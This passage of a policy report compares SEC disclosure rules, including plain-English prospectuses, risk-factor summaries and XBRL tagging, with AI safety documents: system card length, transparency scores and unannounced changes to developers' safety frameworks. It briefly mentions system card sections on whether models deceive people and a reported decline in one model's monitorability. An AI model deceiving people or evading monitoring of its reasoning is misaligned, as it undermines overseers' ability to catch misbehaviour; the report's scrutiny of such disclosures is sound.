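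AI readers don't fix every kind of dilution. They can detect that a test from the last card is missing from the new one, but they can't recover a score the developer never stated or detect a test the developer never mentioned. They may also make their users too confident in the answers. Liu and Liu cite an experiment by Croom (2026) in which an AI assistant raised investors' confidence in their information more than it improved their judgement. People in the adding-up experiment were similarly overconfident in their own sums.

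Writers will probably adapt too, and AI developers are better placed to do so than the companies that Cao and colleagues studied. They know more than anyone about how AI models process text, and the assistant that summarises a system card may be a product of the company that wrote it. There is no evidence that a developer has exploited this, and readers can protect themselves by using a competitor's model. They could also adapt the remedy that worked for Liu and Liu by having the AI list the result, the threshold and the previous model's result for each danger before it gives an overall assessment, though someone would still have to decide which dangers to include.

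## What plain-English rules, summaries and XBRL changed

The SEC was trying to make filings easier for investors to process long before AI could read them. It has told companies how to write, made some of them add summaries and had them label their figures so that software can read them. Each rule took effect on a known date, so researchers could check what companies and investors did afterwards, and sometimes compare companies that were covered by the rule with those that weren't yet.

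### Plain English in prospectuses

A company that sells shares to the public for the first time, in an initial public offering (IPO), publishes a prospectus that describes its business and the risks of investing in it. Since October 1998 the SEC has required companies to write the summary and the risk section in plain English, which it defined as short sentences, the active voice, concrete words, tables and bullet points, and no legal jargon or double negatives. It encouraged companies to write the rest of the prospectus and their other filings the same way.

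Loughran and McDonald (2014), in *Regulation and financial disclosure*, studied prospectuses and 10-Ks from 1994 to 2009 and found that the plain-English rule made a real difference to how managers wrote. For 10-Ks, the SEC only encouraged plain English. After 1998, firms were more likely to improve the style of a 10-K when they were about to issue shares, and firms with better corporate governance were more likely to comply. Encouragement seems to have worked best on companies that needed to attract investors or were already well run, which aren't the companies a regulator would worry about most.

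McClane (2018), in *Regulating Substance Through Form*, traced the plain-English rule's effect over time in 2,255 IPO prospectuses. McClane counted how often each prospectus followed or broke each of the SEC's instructions, standardized the counts so that common faults such as long sentences didn't outweigh rare ones such as double negatives, and combined them into one compliance score. Scores were fairly steady until the SEC announced the rule in January 1998. They then rose steeply in every section, including those the rule didn't cover, peaked in mid-2000 and fell. In the managers' discussion of results, one of the most technical sections, they ended well below their level before the rule. Only the section on how the company would use the money kept its gains.

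The rule applied to every prospectus at once, so McClane had no unaffected prospectuses for comparison. The rise and the peak also coincide with the dot-com boom, when an unusual set of companies went public. McClane adjusted for industry and offering size, which reduces this problem but probably doesn't eliminate it. The later decline may have happened because the SEC and the lawyers stopped paying attention, and new rules also required more technical content. Expense and delay are poor explanations, because companies that wrote plainly had no higher legal fees and took no longer to complete their offerings.

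McClane also measured boilerplate, by comparing the words in each prospectus with those in other recent prospectuses from the same industry. The measure, cosine similarity, treats a text as a list of word counts. If one text uses "risk" twice and "market" once, and another uses "risk" once and "market" twice, their similarity is

(2 × 1 + 1 × 2) ÷ (√5 × √5) = 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8.

Texts that use the same words the same number of times get a similarity score of 1, and texts with no words in common score 0. Whole prospectuses averaged 0.37, and risk sections averaged almost as much. Boilerplate declined after the 1998 plain-English rule and began rising again in 2003.

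In that same year the SEC issued guidance on copied language in the managers' discussion of results. This is a better test than the 1998 rule because the other sections of the same prospectuses can serve as a comparison. Copying rose more in the targeted section than elsewhere, so if the guidance had any effect, it was the opposite of what the SEC intended. McClane suggests that the SEC's scrutiny made lawyers cautious, and that wording the SEC had already accepted felt safer than new wording. AI developers' lawyers might react similarly to California's ban on misleading statements, by reusing phrasing that a regulator has not challenged.

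The evidence that investors gained is weaker. IPO shares usually jump on the first day because banks price them below what the market would pay, and a bigger jump tends to mean that investors were less sure what the company was worth. Shares jumped more where the prospectus broke more of the plain-English rules, but the link between the overall plain-English score and the jump was not statistically significant.

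The SEC's plain-English rule proved weak even though the agency had leverage that California lacks. SEC staff comment on draft prospectuses, and answering their comments can delay a share sale that a company badly wants to complete. A plain-English rule for system cards would have no such reviewers unless lawmakers also gave someone the job.

### Summaries of long risk sections

In 2005 the SEC extended the risk section from prospectuses to annual reports. Paul Atkins, a commissioner then and the SEC's chair now, recalled in a February 2026 speech, published as *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*, that the commissioners expected two or three pages on what worried managers most. The section has instead become one of the longest in the average 10-K.

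Under a rule that the SEC adopted in August 2020, a company whose risk section runs past 15 pages must add a summary of no more than two pages. The SEC predicted that some companies would shorten the section to avoid writing the summary. *SEC Risk Factor Disclosure Rules*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, gives the first year's results for 439 companies in the S&P 500. About 83 (19 percent) had more than 15 pages of risks, and another 32 had cut theirs from more than 15 pages to 15 or fewer. So at least a quarter of the companies with long sections responded as the SEC had hoped. Most of the others kept the long section and added a summary, which made the filing longer.

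Even this modest effect faded. *"Risk Factor" Sections Keep Getting Lengthier, But Don't Blame the Lawyers!* (2023) describes research by the accounting firm Deloitte, which found that the numbers of pages and risks were still growing after two years. In the third year the average steadied at 13.5 pages and 31.5 risks, and about a quarter of the companies needed a summary.

Only companies near the threshold had much reason to change anything. A company with 16 pages could avoid the summary by cutting one page, but a company with 40 would have had to cut 25 to avoid writing two.

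The rule also left in place the main reason for the length, which is that each extra warning helps protect the company against lawsuits. Atkins calls the section "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers" and has suggested two ways to shorten it. The SEC or the companies themselves could publish a list of risks that most businesses face, such as natural disasters and new legislation, and each company could refer to the list instead of writing its own. Alternatively, the SEC could protect companies from liability for leaving out the effects of widely publicised events that are likely to affect most companies.

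The 2020 rule also made companies separate general risks from those specific to the business. *The impact of risk factor categorization and summary disclosures* (2021) predicts that this separation makes investors see more risk, and that managers could weaken the effect by adding more general risks. A summary can't fully protect against this, because the same company writes both the summary and the full disclosure.

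### A shorter document for fund investors

In December 2007 the SEC proposed letting mutual funds send investors a summary prospectus of two to four pages instead of the full document, which sometimes ran to hundreds of pages. Before the SEC adopted the idea, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2011) tested it on 186 non-teaching staff at Harvard in *How Does Simplified Disclosure Affect Individuals’ Mutual Fund Choices?* Each participant divided an imaginary $100,000 among four share funds and another $100,000 among four bond funds. The researchers picked one of the two portfolios and paid the participant 0.1 percent of what it would have been worth after the next month or year, or about $100.

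A third of the participants received only the full prospectuses and a third received only summaries. The rest received summaries and could ask for the full documents, though very few did. People with summaries spent 22.5 minutes choosing funds, compared with 31.2 minutes for people with full prospectuses, and the two groups chose much the same funds. Beshears and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in the fees people paid, the past returns of their funds or their confidence afterwards.

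The summary also failed to prevent an expensive mistake. Many of the funds charged a load, a one-off fee for buying or selling. Someone who pays a 2 percent load and sells after a month comes out ahead only if the fund beats a fund without a load by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.98, or about 1.02, in that one month. Keeping up that pace for a year would mean

(1 ÷ 0.98)^12 ≈ 1.27,

or finishing 27 percent ahead. No sensible investor expects that, so people investing for a month should have picked whatever had the lowest load. They chose funds with average loads of 3 percent when they could have paid 1 percent, and they did so whichever document they had in front of them.

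The two-page summary stated the fees clearly, so participants didn't have to search for them, but they still had to work out how a load affects someone who sells after a month. Beshears and colleagues contrast their result with an experiment by Kozup, Howlett and Pagano (2008), in which summary information did change people's views by making them pay more attention to past performance. Those summaries were much shorter and emphasised how each fund compared with similar ones. But the funds were fictional and the participants had no money at stake, so the contrast is only weak evidence that comparison matters more than brevity.

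The participants were better educated than most investors, and Beshears and colleagues discarded more than a hundred other people's answers because of errors in the test materials, though including those answers didn't change the result. Saving nine minutes is still useful. A two-page summary of a 319-page system card would save hours, and someone who would never have opened the card might read the summary.

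*Promise & Peril of Plain English* covers every summary prospectus that funds filed between 2010 and 2020 and finds that many are long, complex and hard to read. The summaries that California requires from AI developers could have the same problems.

The Harvard researchers learned of the SEC's proposal in mid-January 2008 and sent the agency preliminary results from their experiment by the end of February. A state could find out about as quickly whether a proposed summary of safety tests helps anyone.

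### When courts treat a disclosed fact as hidden

In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. It rejected a looser test partly because frightened managers might "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". A company that discloses a material fact can still lose under the buried facts doctrine. According to Inquirer Business' *Buried facts doctrine in securities regulation* (2015), the doctrine applies when the fact sits in a voluminous document or is in scattered pieces that a reasonable investor wouldn't connect. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Questions Raised on Required Clarity of Disclosures in SEC Filings* (2020) describes a Delaware case in which the defendants argued that shareholders could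 work out that an affiliate of the company's financial adviser stood to receive 40 percent of $14.025 million, or about $5.6 million. The court replied that it expected an adviser's conflicts of interest to be disclosed "in plain English in one place". But the law firm calls the doctrine "seldom-invoked", and courts sometimes decline to apply it. *No equitable relief for missed notice of meeting* (2006) describes one such ruling, and gives a footnote on the next-to-last page of a prospectus as an example of burying. Shareholders bring most of these cases themselves, but only the attorney general can sue under SB 53, so a judge could consider whether a worrying result on page 240 of a system card was buried only if the attorney general brought a case.

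### How a tagged figure works

Rules on wording and length try to help people read. XBRL, short for eXtensible Business Reporting Language, makes the position of a figure in the document irrelevant. Suppose that an invented company, Acme, reports its revenue as "4,250" in a table headed "in millions". A person works out what the number means from the heading, the row and the column. A program needs the same information in a label attached to the number:

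| Part of the label | Acme's entry | What it tells a program |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Revenues, from the standard list | What kind of figure this is |
| Context | Acme, January 1 to December 31, 2025 | Whose figure it is and for what period |
| Unit | US dollars | What the number counts |
| Scale | 6 | Multiply by 10^6, so the figure is $4,250,000,000 |
| Decimals | −6 | Acme rounded to the nearest million |

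A program can now request 2025 revenue for thousands of companies and receive a table without opening their reports. It can retrieve a tagged figure as easily from page 140 as from page 2.

The standard list, called a taxonomy, contains thousands of concepts and a definition for each. XBRL depends mainly on these definitions. American accountants had already spent decades debating what counts as revenue or a lease, and where they had agreed, a tag only had to refer to the existing definition.

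The SEC phased in the requirement by company size. The largest companies, with more than $5 billion of publicly traded shares, began with reporting periods ending after June 15, 2009. Other large companies followed a year later, and all remaining companies in 2011. In its first year, each company tagged each note to its accounts as a single block of text. From the second year, it also tagged the individual figures in the notes. According to XBRL US, a nonprofit that promotes the standard, the SEC set a similar requirement for mutual funds in 2009 and extended it to other kinds of fund over time.

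At first, companies filed the tagged data in a separate file, which could differ from the report that people read. In 2018 the SEC adopted Inline XBRL, which puts the tags inside the readable report, and companies moved to it between 2019 and 2021.

Labelled blocks of text are much less useful than labelled figures. A program can use a tag to find a company's risk section, but not to determine whether the warnings there are serious or copied from a competitor.

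### Companies' own tags, and their mistakes

No standard list of tags can cover everything that companies report, so a company may create its own tags, known as extensions. Acme would probably need one to report its sales from repairing lighthouses. A program can find a figure tagged this way and read its amount, date and currency, but it can't compare the figure with another company's automatically because it can't determine whether their tags mean the same thing.

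In a 2011 study of early filings, Roger Debreceny and colleagues concluded that about 40 percent of the extensions were unnecessary, because the standard list already had a tag with the same meaning. A company that labels ordinary revenue "Acme net revenue" drops out of any automatic comparison of revenues. The usual cause is probably haste or a poor search of a very long list, but a company that compares badly with its rivals would have a reason not to search carefully. The European Union's rules for company reports partly address this by making companies link most extensions in their main financial statements to the closest standard concept with a wider meaning.

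There can also be too many standard tags. The US list has had several for revenue, which differ in whether they include certain taxes or income from sources other than customer contracts. Two honest companies can choose different tags, and a program that searches for only one tag will miss the company that used the other.

Companies also make plain errors in tagging. If Acme enters a scale of 3 instead of 6, its tagged revenue shrinks to $4.25 million. If the standard list defines a cost as a positive number and Acme enters it as negative, a program will add the cost to profit. Debreceny and colleagues (2010) studied the first round of filings, from about 400 large companies, and found errors in roughly a quarter. Software can now catch many of these errors before filing, for example by checking whether the parts add up to the total. But the SEC doesn't require auditors to check the tags,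 so readers have less assurance that the tagged figures are right than they have for the figures on the page.

Custom XBRL tags would be a far bigger problem in a system card than in a 10-K, because most of the dangerous-capability tests in a system card are the developer's own.

### Four studies of what tagging did to investors

Because the largest companies started first, researchers could compare companies that had begun tagging with companies that hadn't. Suppose that around a 10-K filing the spread, the gap between the price at which dealers will buy a share and the price at which they will sell it, goes from 0.10 to 0.12 percent at companies that have started tagging. At companies that haven't, it goes from 0.20 to 0.19 percent. The estimated effect of tagging is the change at tagging companies minus the change at the others:

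0.02 − (−0.01) = 0.03 percentage points.

Subtracting the change at the other companies removes the effect of anything that affected all companies equally, but not of anything that affected only the largest. This matters because the first wave came just after the financial crisis, which may have affected the largest companies differently.

The results of four studies of the XBRL mandate seem to contradict each other: Elizabeth Blankespoor, Brian Miller and Hal White (2014); Yi Dong and three co-authors (2016); Nilabhra Bhattacharya, Young Jun Cho and Jae Kim (2018); and Blankespoor (2019).

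| Study | What it examined | Result after tagging began |
|---|---|---|
| Blankespoor, Miller and White (2014) | Spreads around 10-K filings in the first year | Spreads widened, a sign of a bigger information gap between investors |
| Dong and co-authors (2016) | How closely each share price moved with the rest of the market | Prices moved less with the market, a sign that they contained more information about the individual company |
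| Bhattacharya, Cho and Kim (2018) | How small and large institutions traded on news in 10-Ks | Small institutions gained on large ones |
| Blankespoor (2019) | How many figures companies gave in the notes to their accounts | Companies gave more figures once they had to tag each one |

The same event can widen spreads and make prices better informed. Dealers who quote prices to everyone lose money to traders who know more, so they widen the spread to protect themselves. If a few investors build software that pulls every figure out of a 10-K within minutes, their trades will push the price towards the company's real value. But dealers can't tell who has the software, so they widen the spread for everyone, and an individual buying a few shares pays slightly more to trade.

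Timing explains some of the remaining difference between the 2014 and 2018 results. In 2009 only investors with programmers could do much with the tagged data, and a 2012 study by Trevor Harris and Suzanne Morsfield at Columbia Business School found that few investors and analysts used it, partly because they didn't trust its accuracy. Data companies and the SEC later packaged the data so that small funds could use it without writing their own software. This helped small funds more than large ones that had already paid people to type the same figures into a database. The two results are therefore compatible, and the 2018 one concerns different readers, since small institutions are still professionals. None of these four results shows that people managing their own savings understood filings any better.

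The 2019 study found that companies gave more figures in their notes once software could pick them out. One likely reason is that missing figures became easier to notice, because an analyst or an SEC official could list every company in an industry that reported a figure and see which ones hadn't. Another is that companies have more reason to publish a figure when people will use it. Either way, the notes grew longer because they had become easier to use, which is another reason not to treat length as a sign of concealment. The extra figures also make the other studies harder to interpret, because some of what investors gained may have come from those figures and not from the tags.

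Each measure has weaknesses. For example, a share price that moves independently of the market may reflect rumour and noise as well as information about the company, and economists have argued for years about how much of each. Taken together, though, the studies support the conclusion that tagging helped readers who had tools to use it, and helped more of them as the tools became cheaper. Tagging worked because accountants had already agreed on what the figures meant.

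The tools matter more as software does more of the reading. *Disclosure Scriptability* (2018) describes how analysis of SEC filings has moved from investors and analysts towards programmers and their computers. An AI model can now extract figures from an untagged table, which weakens the case for using tags to find them, but it can't make two companies' figures comparable if the companies defined them differently.

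### What the SEC proposed in 2025 and 2026

The SEC now wants companies to disclose less. In May 2025 it asked for comments on its rules for reporting executives' pay, and in January 2026 its chair opened a review of most other disclosures that companies must make outside their accounts (*SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, 2026). One complaint is length. JD Supra's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures* cites a 2015 survey in which investors said that the ideal proxy statement, the document shareholders receive before they vote, would be 25 pages long. The average among 3,000 American companies was 80 pages.

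On November 13, 2026, the SEC proposed to shorten the pay section of these documents. Companies currently give detailed pay figures for up to seven people. Under the SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), they would concentrate on the chief executive and the chief financial officer and fill in fewer tables. If the SEC adopts the rule in 2027, most companies would first have to follow it in 2029, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026). The 1998 and 2020 rules asked companies to express the same content better, and companies gradually stopped doing so. The new proposal would remove required content, so companies would include the dropped tables only if they chose to.

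Other proposals would reduce the amount of tagged data. One would let companies report their results twice a year instead of four times. XBRL International's *SEC proposes option for semi-annual reporting* points out that companies choosing this would stop filing two of their three interim reports, along with the tagged figures in them. XBRL International has an interest in the format it promotes, but the SEC also accepts, in its own economic analysis, that less frequent data may reduce the benefits of tagging. It lists these benefits as easier trading, cheaper capital, more accurate forecasts by analysts and better use of AI.

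A May 2026 proposal would change which companies count as large or small. XBRL International's *XBRL US warns against rolling back digital disclosure* estimates that over 1,000 companies would move into a category with lighter duties. These companies would stop reporting some pay data and, according to a July comment letter from XBRL US, would also stop tagging some text, such as risk sections. XBRL US says the SEC also asked whether to exempt companies with total assets of $35 million or less from XBRL in some or all of their regular reports. *SEC Reporting Changes Are Coming. Is Your Infrastructure Ready?* (Ouseph, 2026) reported that in mid-October the SEC was still finalising the rules on its 2026 agenda.

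The argument for lighter duties is that small companies can't easily afford heavy ones. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Proposes Rules Simplifying Filer Status Determinations and Increasing Disclosure Accommodations* adds the SEC's belief that the market follows companies more closely when the public holds more of their shares by value. But that belief counts against exempting small companies from tagging, because when few analysts follow a company, its figures may be collected only by software. The companies have also tagged their reports for years, so they have already paid most of the setup cost. And because standard tags are useful for comparing companies, each company that stops using them makes the data on the others less useful.

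## How long, clear and stable AI safety documents are

AI safety documents are too few and too varied for the kind of study that tested the SEC's rules. But anyone can count their pages, and researchers have begun to study what they contain and how companies revise them.

### How long system cards have become

In June 2024 the card for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 model had six pages of test results, according to Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026). Anthropic's recent cards are far longer. The table gives the last printed page number in seven of them.

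| Anthropic's card for | Published | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | 153 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 212 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 245 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 246 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 317 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 194 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Later in 2026 | 212 |

The June card is the 319-page document mentioned at the start of this discussion. Willison (2026) gave that length in *10th June 2026*, a blog post about a disputed safeguard published the day after Anthropic released the card. Anthropic revised the card on June 11, and the revised edition ends on page 317.

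All seven cards come from one company, so they can't show whether other developers' documents have grown too. Some cards also have no page count, such as OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model, which is a web document. Its key points include a decline in the model's monitorability, which is roughly how well people can catch misbehaviour by reading the model's reasoning. A shorter page, OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, gives the company's main findings as a numbered list and links to the full card. A reader can get through the list in ten minutes, but OpenAI decides what goes on it.

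Anthropic's cards haven't grown steadily either. The July card is 123 pages shorter than the June one, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 gives part of the reason. Anthropic judged Opus 5 no more capable overall than Fable 5, and for models that don't advance the frontier it may skip expensive studies that are unlikely to change its view of the risk.

### What fills 317 pages

The contents pages of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 give each section's starting page, so section lengths are easy to work out. The table does the same for Opus 5. The evaluations under the scaling policy, Anthropic's safety framework, cover chemical and biological weapons, the automation of AI research, and the risk from a model with harmful goals.

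| Part of the card | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Front matter and introduction | 14 | 11 |
| Risk evaluations under the scaling policy | 42 | 23 |
| Cyber: skill at hacking, and safeguards against misuse | 12 | 16 |
| Safeguards: responses to harmful requests, bias | 18 | 17 |
| Agent safety: misuse and hijacking of models that act for users | 11 | 10 |
| Alignment: whether the model deceives people or acts against their wishes | 119 | 41 |
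| Model welfare: whether the model might have interests of its own | 34 | 29 |
| Capabilities: scores on general tests of ability | 56 | 43 |
| Appendix | 11 | 4 |
| Total | 317 | 194 |

Alignment takes up 38 percent of the June card. The July card is 123 pages shorter, and cuts to alignment account for 78 of those pages. The two sections most directly about catastrophic misuse, the scaling policy evaluations and cyber, total 54 pages. Anthropic gave slightly more space to general test scores, many of which would also interest a customer choosing a product.

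The part on biological and chemical weapons hasn't grown. *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, lists these tests on 16 pages (88 to 103) of Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model. The June 2026 card also has 16 pages on them.

A count like this roughly measures how much a reader has to get through and where the company put its effort, but it doesn't show how much of the text is padding. For example, the last two pages of the June card are mostly a list of web addresses that Anthropic blocked while testing the model. A specialist needs the list to check that the model couldn't look up the answers, though most readers would call it padding.

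Page counts also don't reflect the order of the material, which improved for readers as the cards grew. In the cards for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the scaling policy evaluations came last, just before the appendix. From Mythos Preview onwards they have come straight after the introduction. In the June card, the summary on page 3 already gives Anthropic's conclusion that the model falls short of its threshold for help with novel biological weapons, and adds that "this is a much less clear judgment than for previous models". This early placement suggests that Anthropic was not trying to bury the result.

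A shorter card may contain less information. The June card has seven pages on how well people can monitor the model's written reasoning, but the July card's table of contents lists no section on the subject. Anthropic may have skipped the tests, run them and left them out, or covered them briefly elsewhere, and readers can't tell which from the page count.

A longer system card can still disclose less on a particular subject. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares the June card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contaminated training data, meaning data that contains test questions or their answers. It also judged that Anthropic still disclosed more about contamination than its competitors did.

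Length and repetition affect even dedicated readers. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card* is by a reviewer who covers each major card in detail, but who admitted to skipping parts of this one because of its length and planned to pass quickly over whatever had changed little since the last three cards. That is a sensible way to save time, but it relies on noticing which passages have changed, and the investors studied in *Lazy Prices* were bad at that.

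### Short cards and missing results

Most AI models have very little documentation. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) examined models on Hugging Face, a platform where anyone can share them. A third had no model card. The roughly 1.25 million existing cards had a median length of 238 words and ranged from 11 characters to about 2.8 million words. Most of these models come from people and small teams whom the new laws don't cover, so the figures describe general documentation practice and are weak evidence of what frontier developers do.

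But some well-known developers have published almost nothing on the most serious risks. In its 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute found more than ten biological and chemical evaluations in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, with results for human and AI baselines. It found none for R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The institute's broader *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to DeepSeek, xAI and the French company Mistral, which came last. The index grades companies' safety practices as well as what they publish, so a low grade doesn't prove that a company's documents are thin. For R1, though, the problem in 2025 was plainly omission, which a limit on length would not have fixed.

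### Scoring what the documents contain

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about the way they build and release their models. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. The 2025 edition scored several companies for the first time and changed some of its questions, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean any company became more secretive. Companies that wrote their own transparency reports and engaged more with the researchers scored considerably higher, which suggests the scores partly measure effort.

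Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid a low score but gain little from standing out. If unravelling worked as the economic models describe, the most open of the five should have wanted to score higher than the others.

In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) examined documentation for five frontier models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, and found 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them, so anyone comparing two cards has to work out which sections match before comparing their contents. More than 90 percent of the Hugging Face cards covered technical subjects such as the model's architecture. About 65 percent covered safety evaluation, often superficially.

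They then scored the documentation of 50 models. Software searched public sources for each topic, and three AI agents voted on whether the information was detailed, only mentioned or absent. A full account of whether a model deceives people was worth four points per model, and the 50 models together lost 148 of the 200 possible points. Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI scored about 80 percent overall, while most providers scored below 60 percent.

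This method measures omission fairly well but can't detect dilution. The software gathers information wherever a company has published it, so scattering an answer across a 300-page card and several blog posts doesn't lower the company's score. The AI agents also judged only how complete the information was, not whether it was true or the tests were good. xAI was among the highest scorers by this method but received a failing grade from the Future of Life Institute the following summer.

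Length can also mislead automated scoring. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found that model card length was among the recurring features in its analysis of popular Hugging Face models. Based on a reading of 20 of the cards, the paper noted that its measure couldn't distinguish a card that is merely long from one that explains the model's limitations and risks.

According to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), most system cards are PDFs or web pages, and very few have a structure that software can use directly. *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025) reorganised model cards into eight modules with 217 standard fields, which cut the prose by about 38 percent on average without losing facts. If this result holds up, more than a third of the prose in a typical card is due to how it is organised. But the people who designed the format also produced the evidence, partly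 from a pilot study. The withdrawal of *Bloated Disclosures* is another reason to be cautious about a single figure for padding.

### Changes that companies don't announce

A safety framework has to stay the same long enough for anyone to hold a company to it. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, calls Stelling and colleagues' assessment of these frameworks the most thorough yet. It scored twelve developers against 65 criteria, but at a single point in time. Two developers happened to revise their frameworks during the work, and Stelling and colleagues listed those changes. They also pointed out that without changelogs, outsiders can't tell whether a company is adapting its framework or weakening it.

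Louis Yiven Zhu, at the Oxford Internet Institute, built a way to measure this. Zhu collected every public version of the frameworks of the twelve developers that published one after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, along with the companies' own accounts of each revision. Seven of the developers had published more than one version. Zhu took twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments through them:

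1. A commitment is any statement in which the company binds itself to a practice, whether the verb is "must" or "may". For each one, Zhu looked for its counterpart in the next version, and also looked for commitments that were new.
2. A change is material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who acts, how strong the obligation is, what the company will disclose or what follows from a result. Rewording at the same strength doesn't count, but changing "will" to "may" does.
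3. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's account would learn that this commitment had changed in this direction. If so, the change is announced. If the account mentions the commitment or its general type without giving the direction or substance, the change is partially announced. If it doesn't mention even the type, the change is silent.

The silent revision rate comes in two forms:

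strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

OpenAI made 42 material changes between the first and second versions of its framework. Zhu classed 18 as announced, 14 as partially announced and 10 as silent. Silent changes made up 24 percent of the total (the lenient rate), or 57 percent with partially announced changes included (the strict rate).

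Meta weakened the consequence of a "high" risk rating from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" and announced the change in its changelog. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold partly by AI progress speeding up, for example to twice its 2020–2024 rate. The new version dropped the number and the dates, while the announcement described the thresholds as "sharpened", so Zhu counts the change as partially announced. In 2024 Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause training or delay releases if its safety measures fell behind. The new text promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" until the measures were ready. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account.

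Eight of the revisions came with an account of the changes. Of the 392 material changes in those revisions, 64 percent were silent on the strict reading and 30 percent on the lenient one. xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them. Counting its 88 material changes as silent would raise the strict figure to 71 percent.

### Long explanations and short lists

*Silent Revision* also bears on dilution by volume, because Zhu recorded how long each company's account was and how many separate items it listed.

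| Revision | Words in the account | Separate items | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 4,710 | 11 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 14,274 | 3 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 1,971 | 12 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 863 | 3 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 358 | 6 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
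| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 1,353 | 7 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version | 291 | 6 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 2,139 | 3 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

Anthropic wrote more than 14,000 words about version 3.0 of its safety policy and still left two thirds of the changes unannounced or only partly announced. Google DeepMind disclosed its changes more fully in 358 words. Anthropic explained at length why it was loosening commitments that had applied regardless of what competitors did, but it never mentioned, for example, that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards.

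Over the eight revisions, the strict rate had a rank correlation of −0.24 with the number of words and −0.58 with the number of items, where −1 would mean that more items always went with a lower rate. Zhu concludes that listing changes helps and length doesn't. The claim about listing is less certain than the claim about length, because a correlation of −0.58 could easily arise by chance with eight revisions, and it shrinks to −0.13 when Zhu divides the number of items by the number of changes they had to cover.

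There is better evidence for redlines, which are marked-up copies showing every edit. Anthropic has published them for five revisions, and Zhu traced one of those revisions in full. The redline marked all five material changes, while the two written accounts published with it left two of the five unannounced or only partly announced. But for those two, the redline showed only that something had changed, not in which direction. The 64 percent figure leaves out all five redlined revisions, so it makes Anthropic's overall record look worse than it is.

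Anthropic can record changes to its documents precisely. When it revised the June system card two days after publishing it, the changelog noted that the single word "further" had been deleted from one section.

### Which changes stay quiet

Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 75 percent weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to a less binding place. Companies also added 173 new commitments, and when those are counted, the share falls to about 48 percent of all material changes.

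Companies were less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. On the strict reading, 70 percent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. This gap appeared in seven of the eight revisions, but there were only 54 strengthenings in total, and some revisions had just two or four. On the lenient reading, the gap nearly disappears, with 33 percent of weakenings and 30 percent of strengthenings silent. Companies mentioned the general subject of weakened and strengthened commitments about equally often, but they were less likely to make clear what had happened to the weakened ones.

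Zhu doesn't infer intent. People who write changelogs may be proudest of what they have added. But a reader who relied on the company's account would get too favourable a picture either way.

There have been too few revisions to show whether the new laws have helped or hurt. The strict rate was 60 percent for the three revisions completed before California's law took effect in January 2026 and 67 percent for the five completed after it. California requires developers to justify changes to their frameworks. Zhu argues that readers also need to know what changed, and proposes that developers list every material change and its direction.

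Zhu found nine cases in which a developer replaced a file without changing its version number. Most of the differences were trivial, such as corrected spelling. But Meta's replacement narrowed the company's framework so that it no longer covered models that merely match the most advanced ones.

Checking a company's account of its changes also requires the old text. Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with California's law and the European code. The framework's changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but the first three were no longer on the site that hosts the framework when Zhu collected the documents. According to one entry, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". Without the earlier text, a reader can't tell whether the new threshold is stricter or looser.

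### How far to trust the 64 percent

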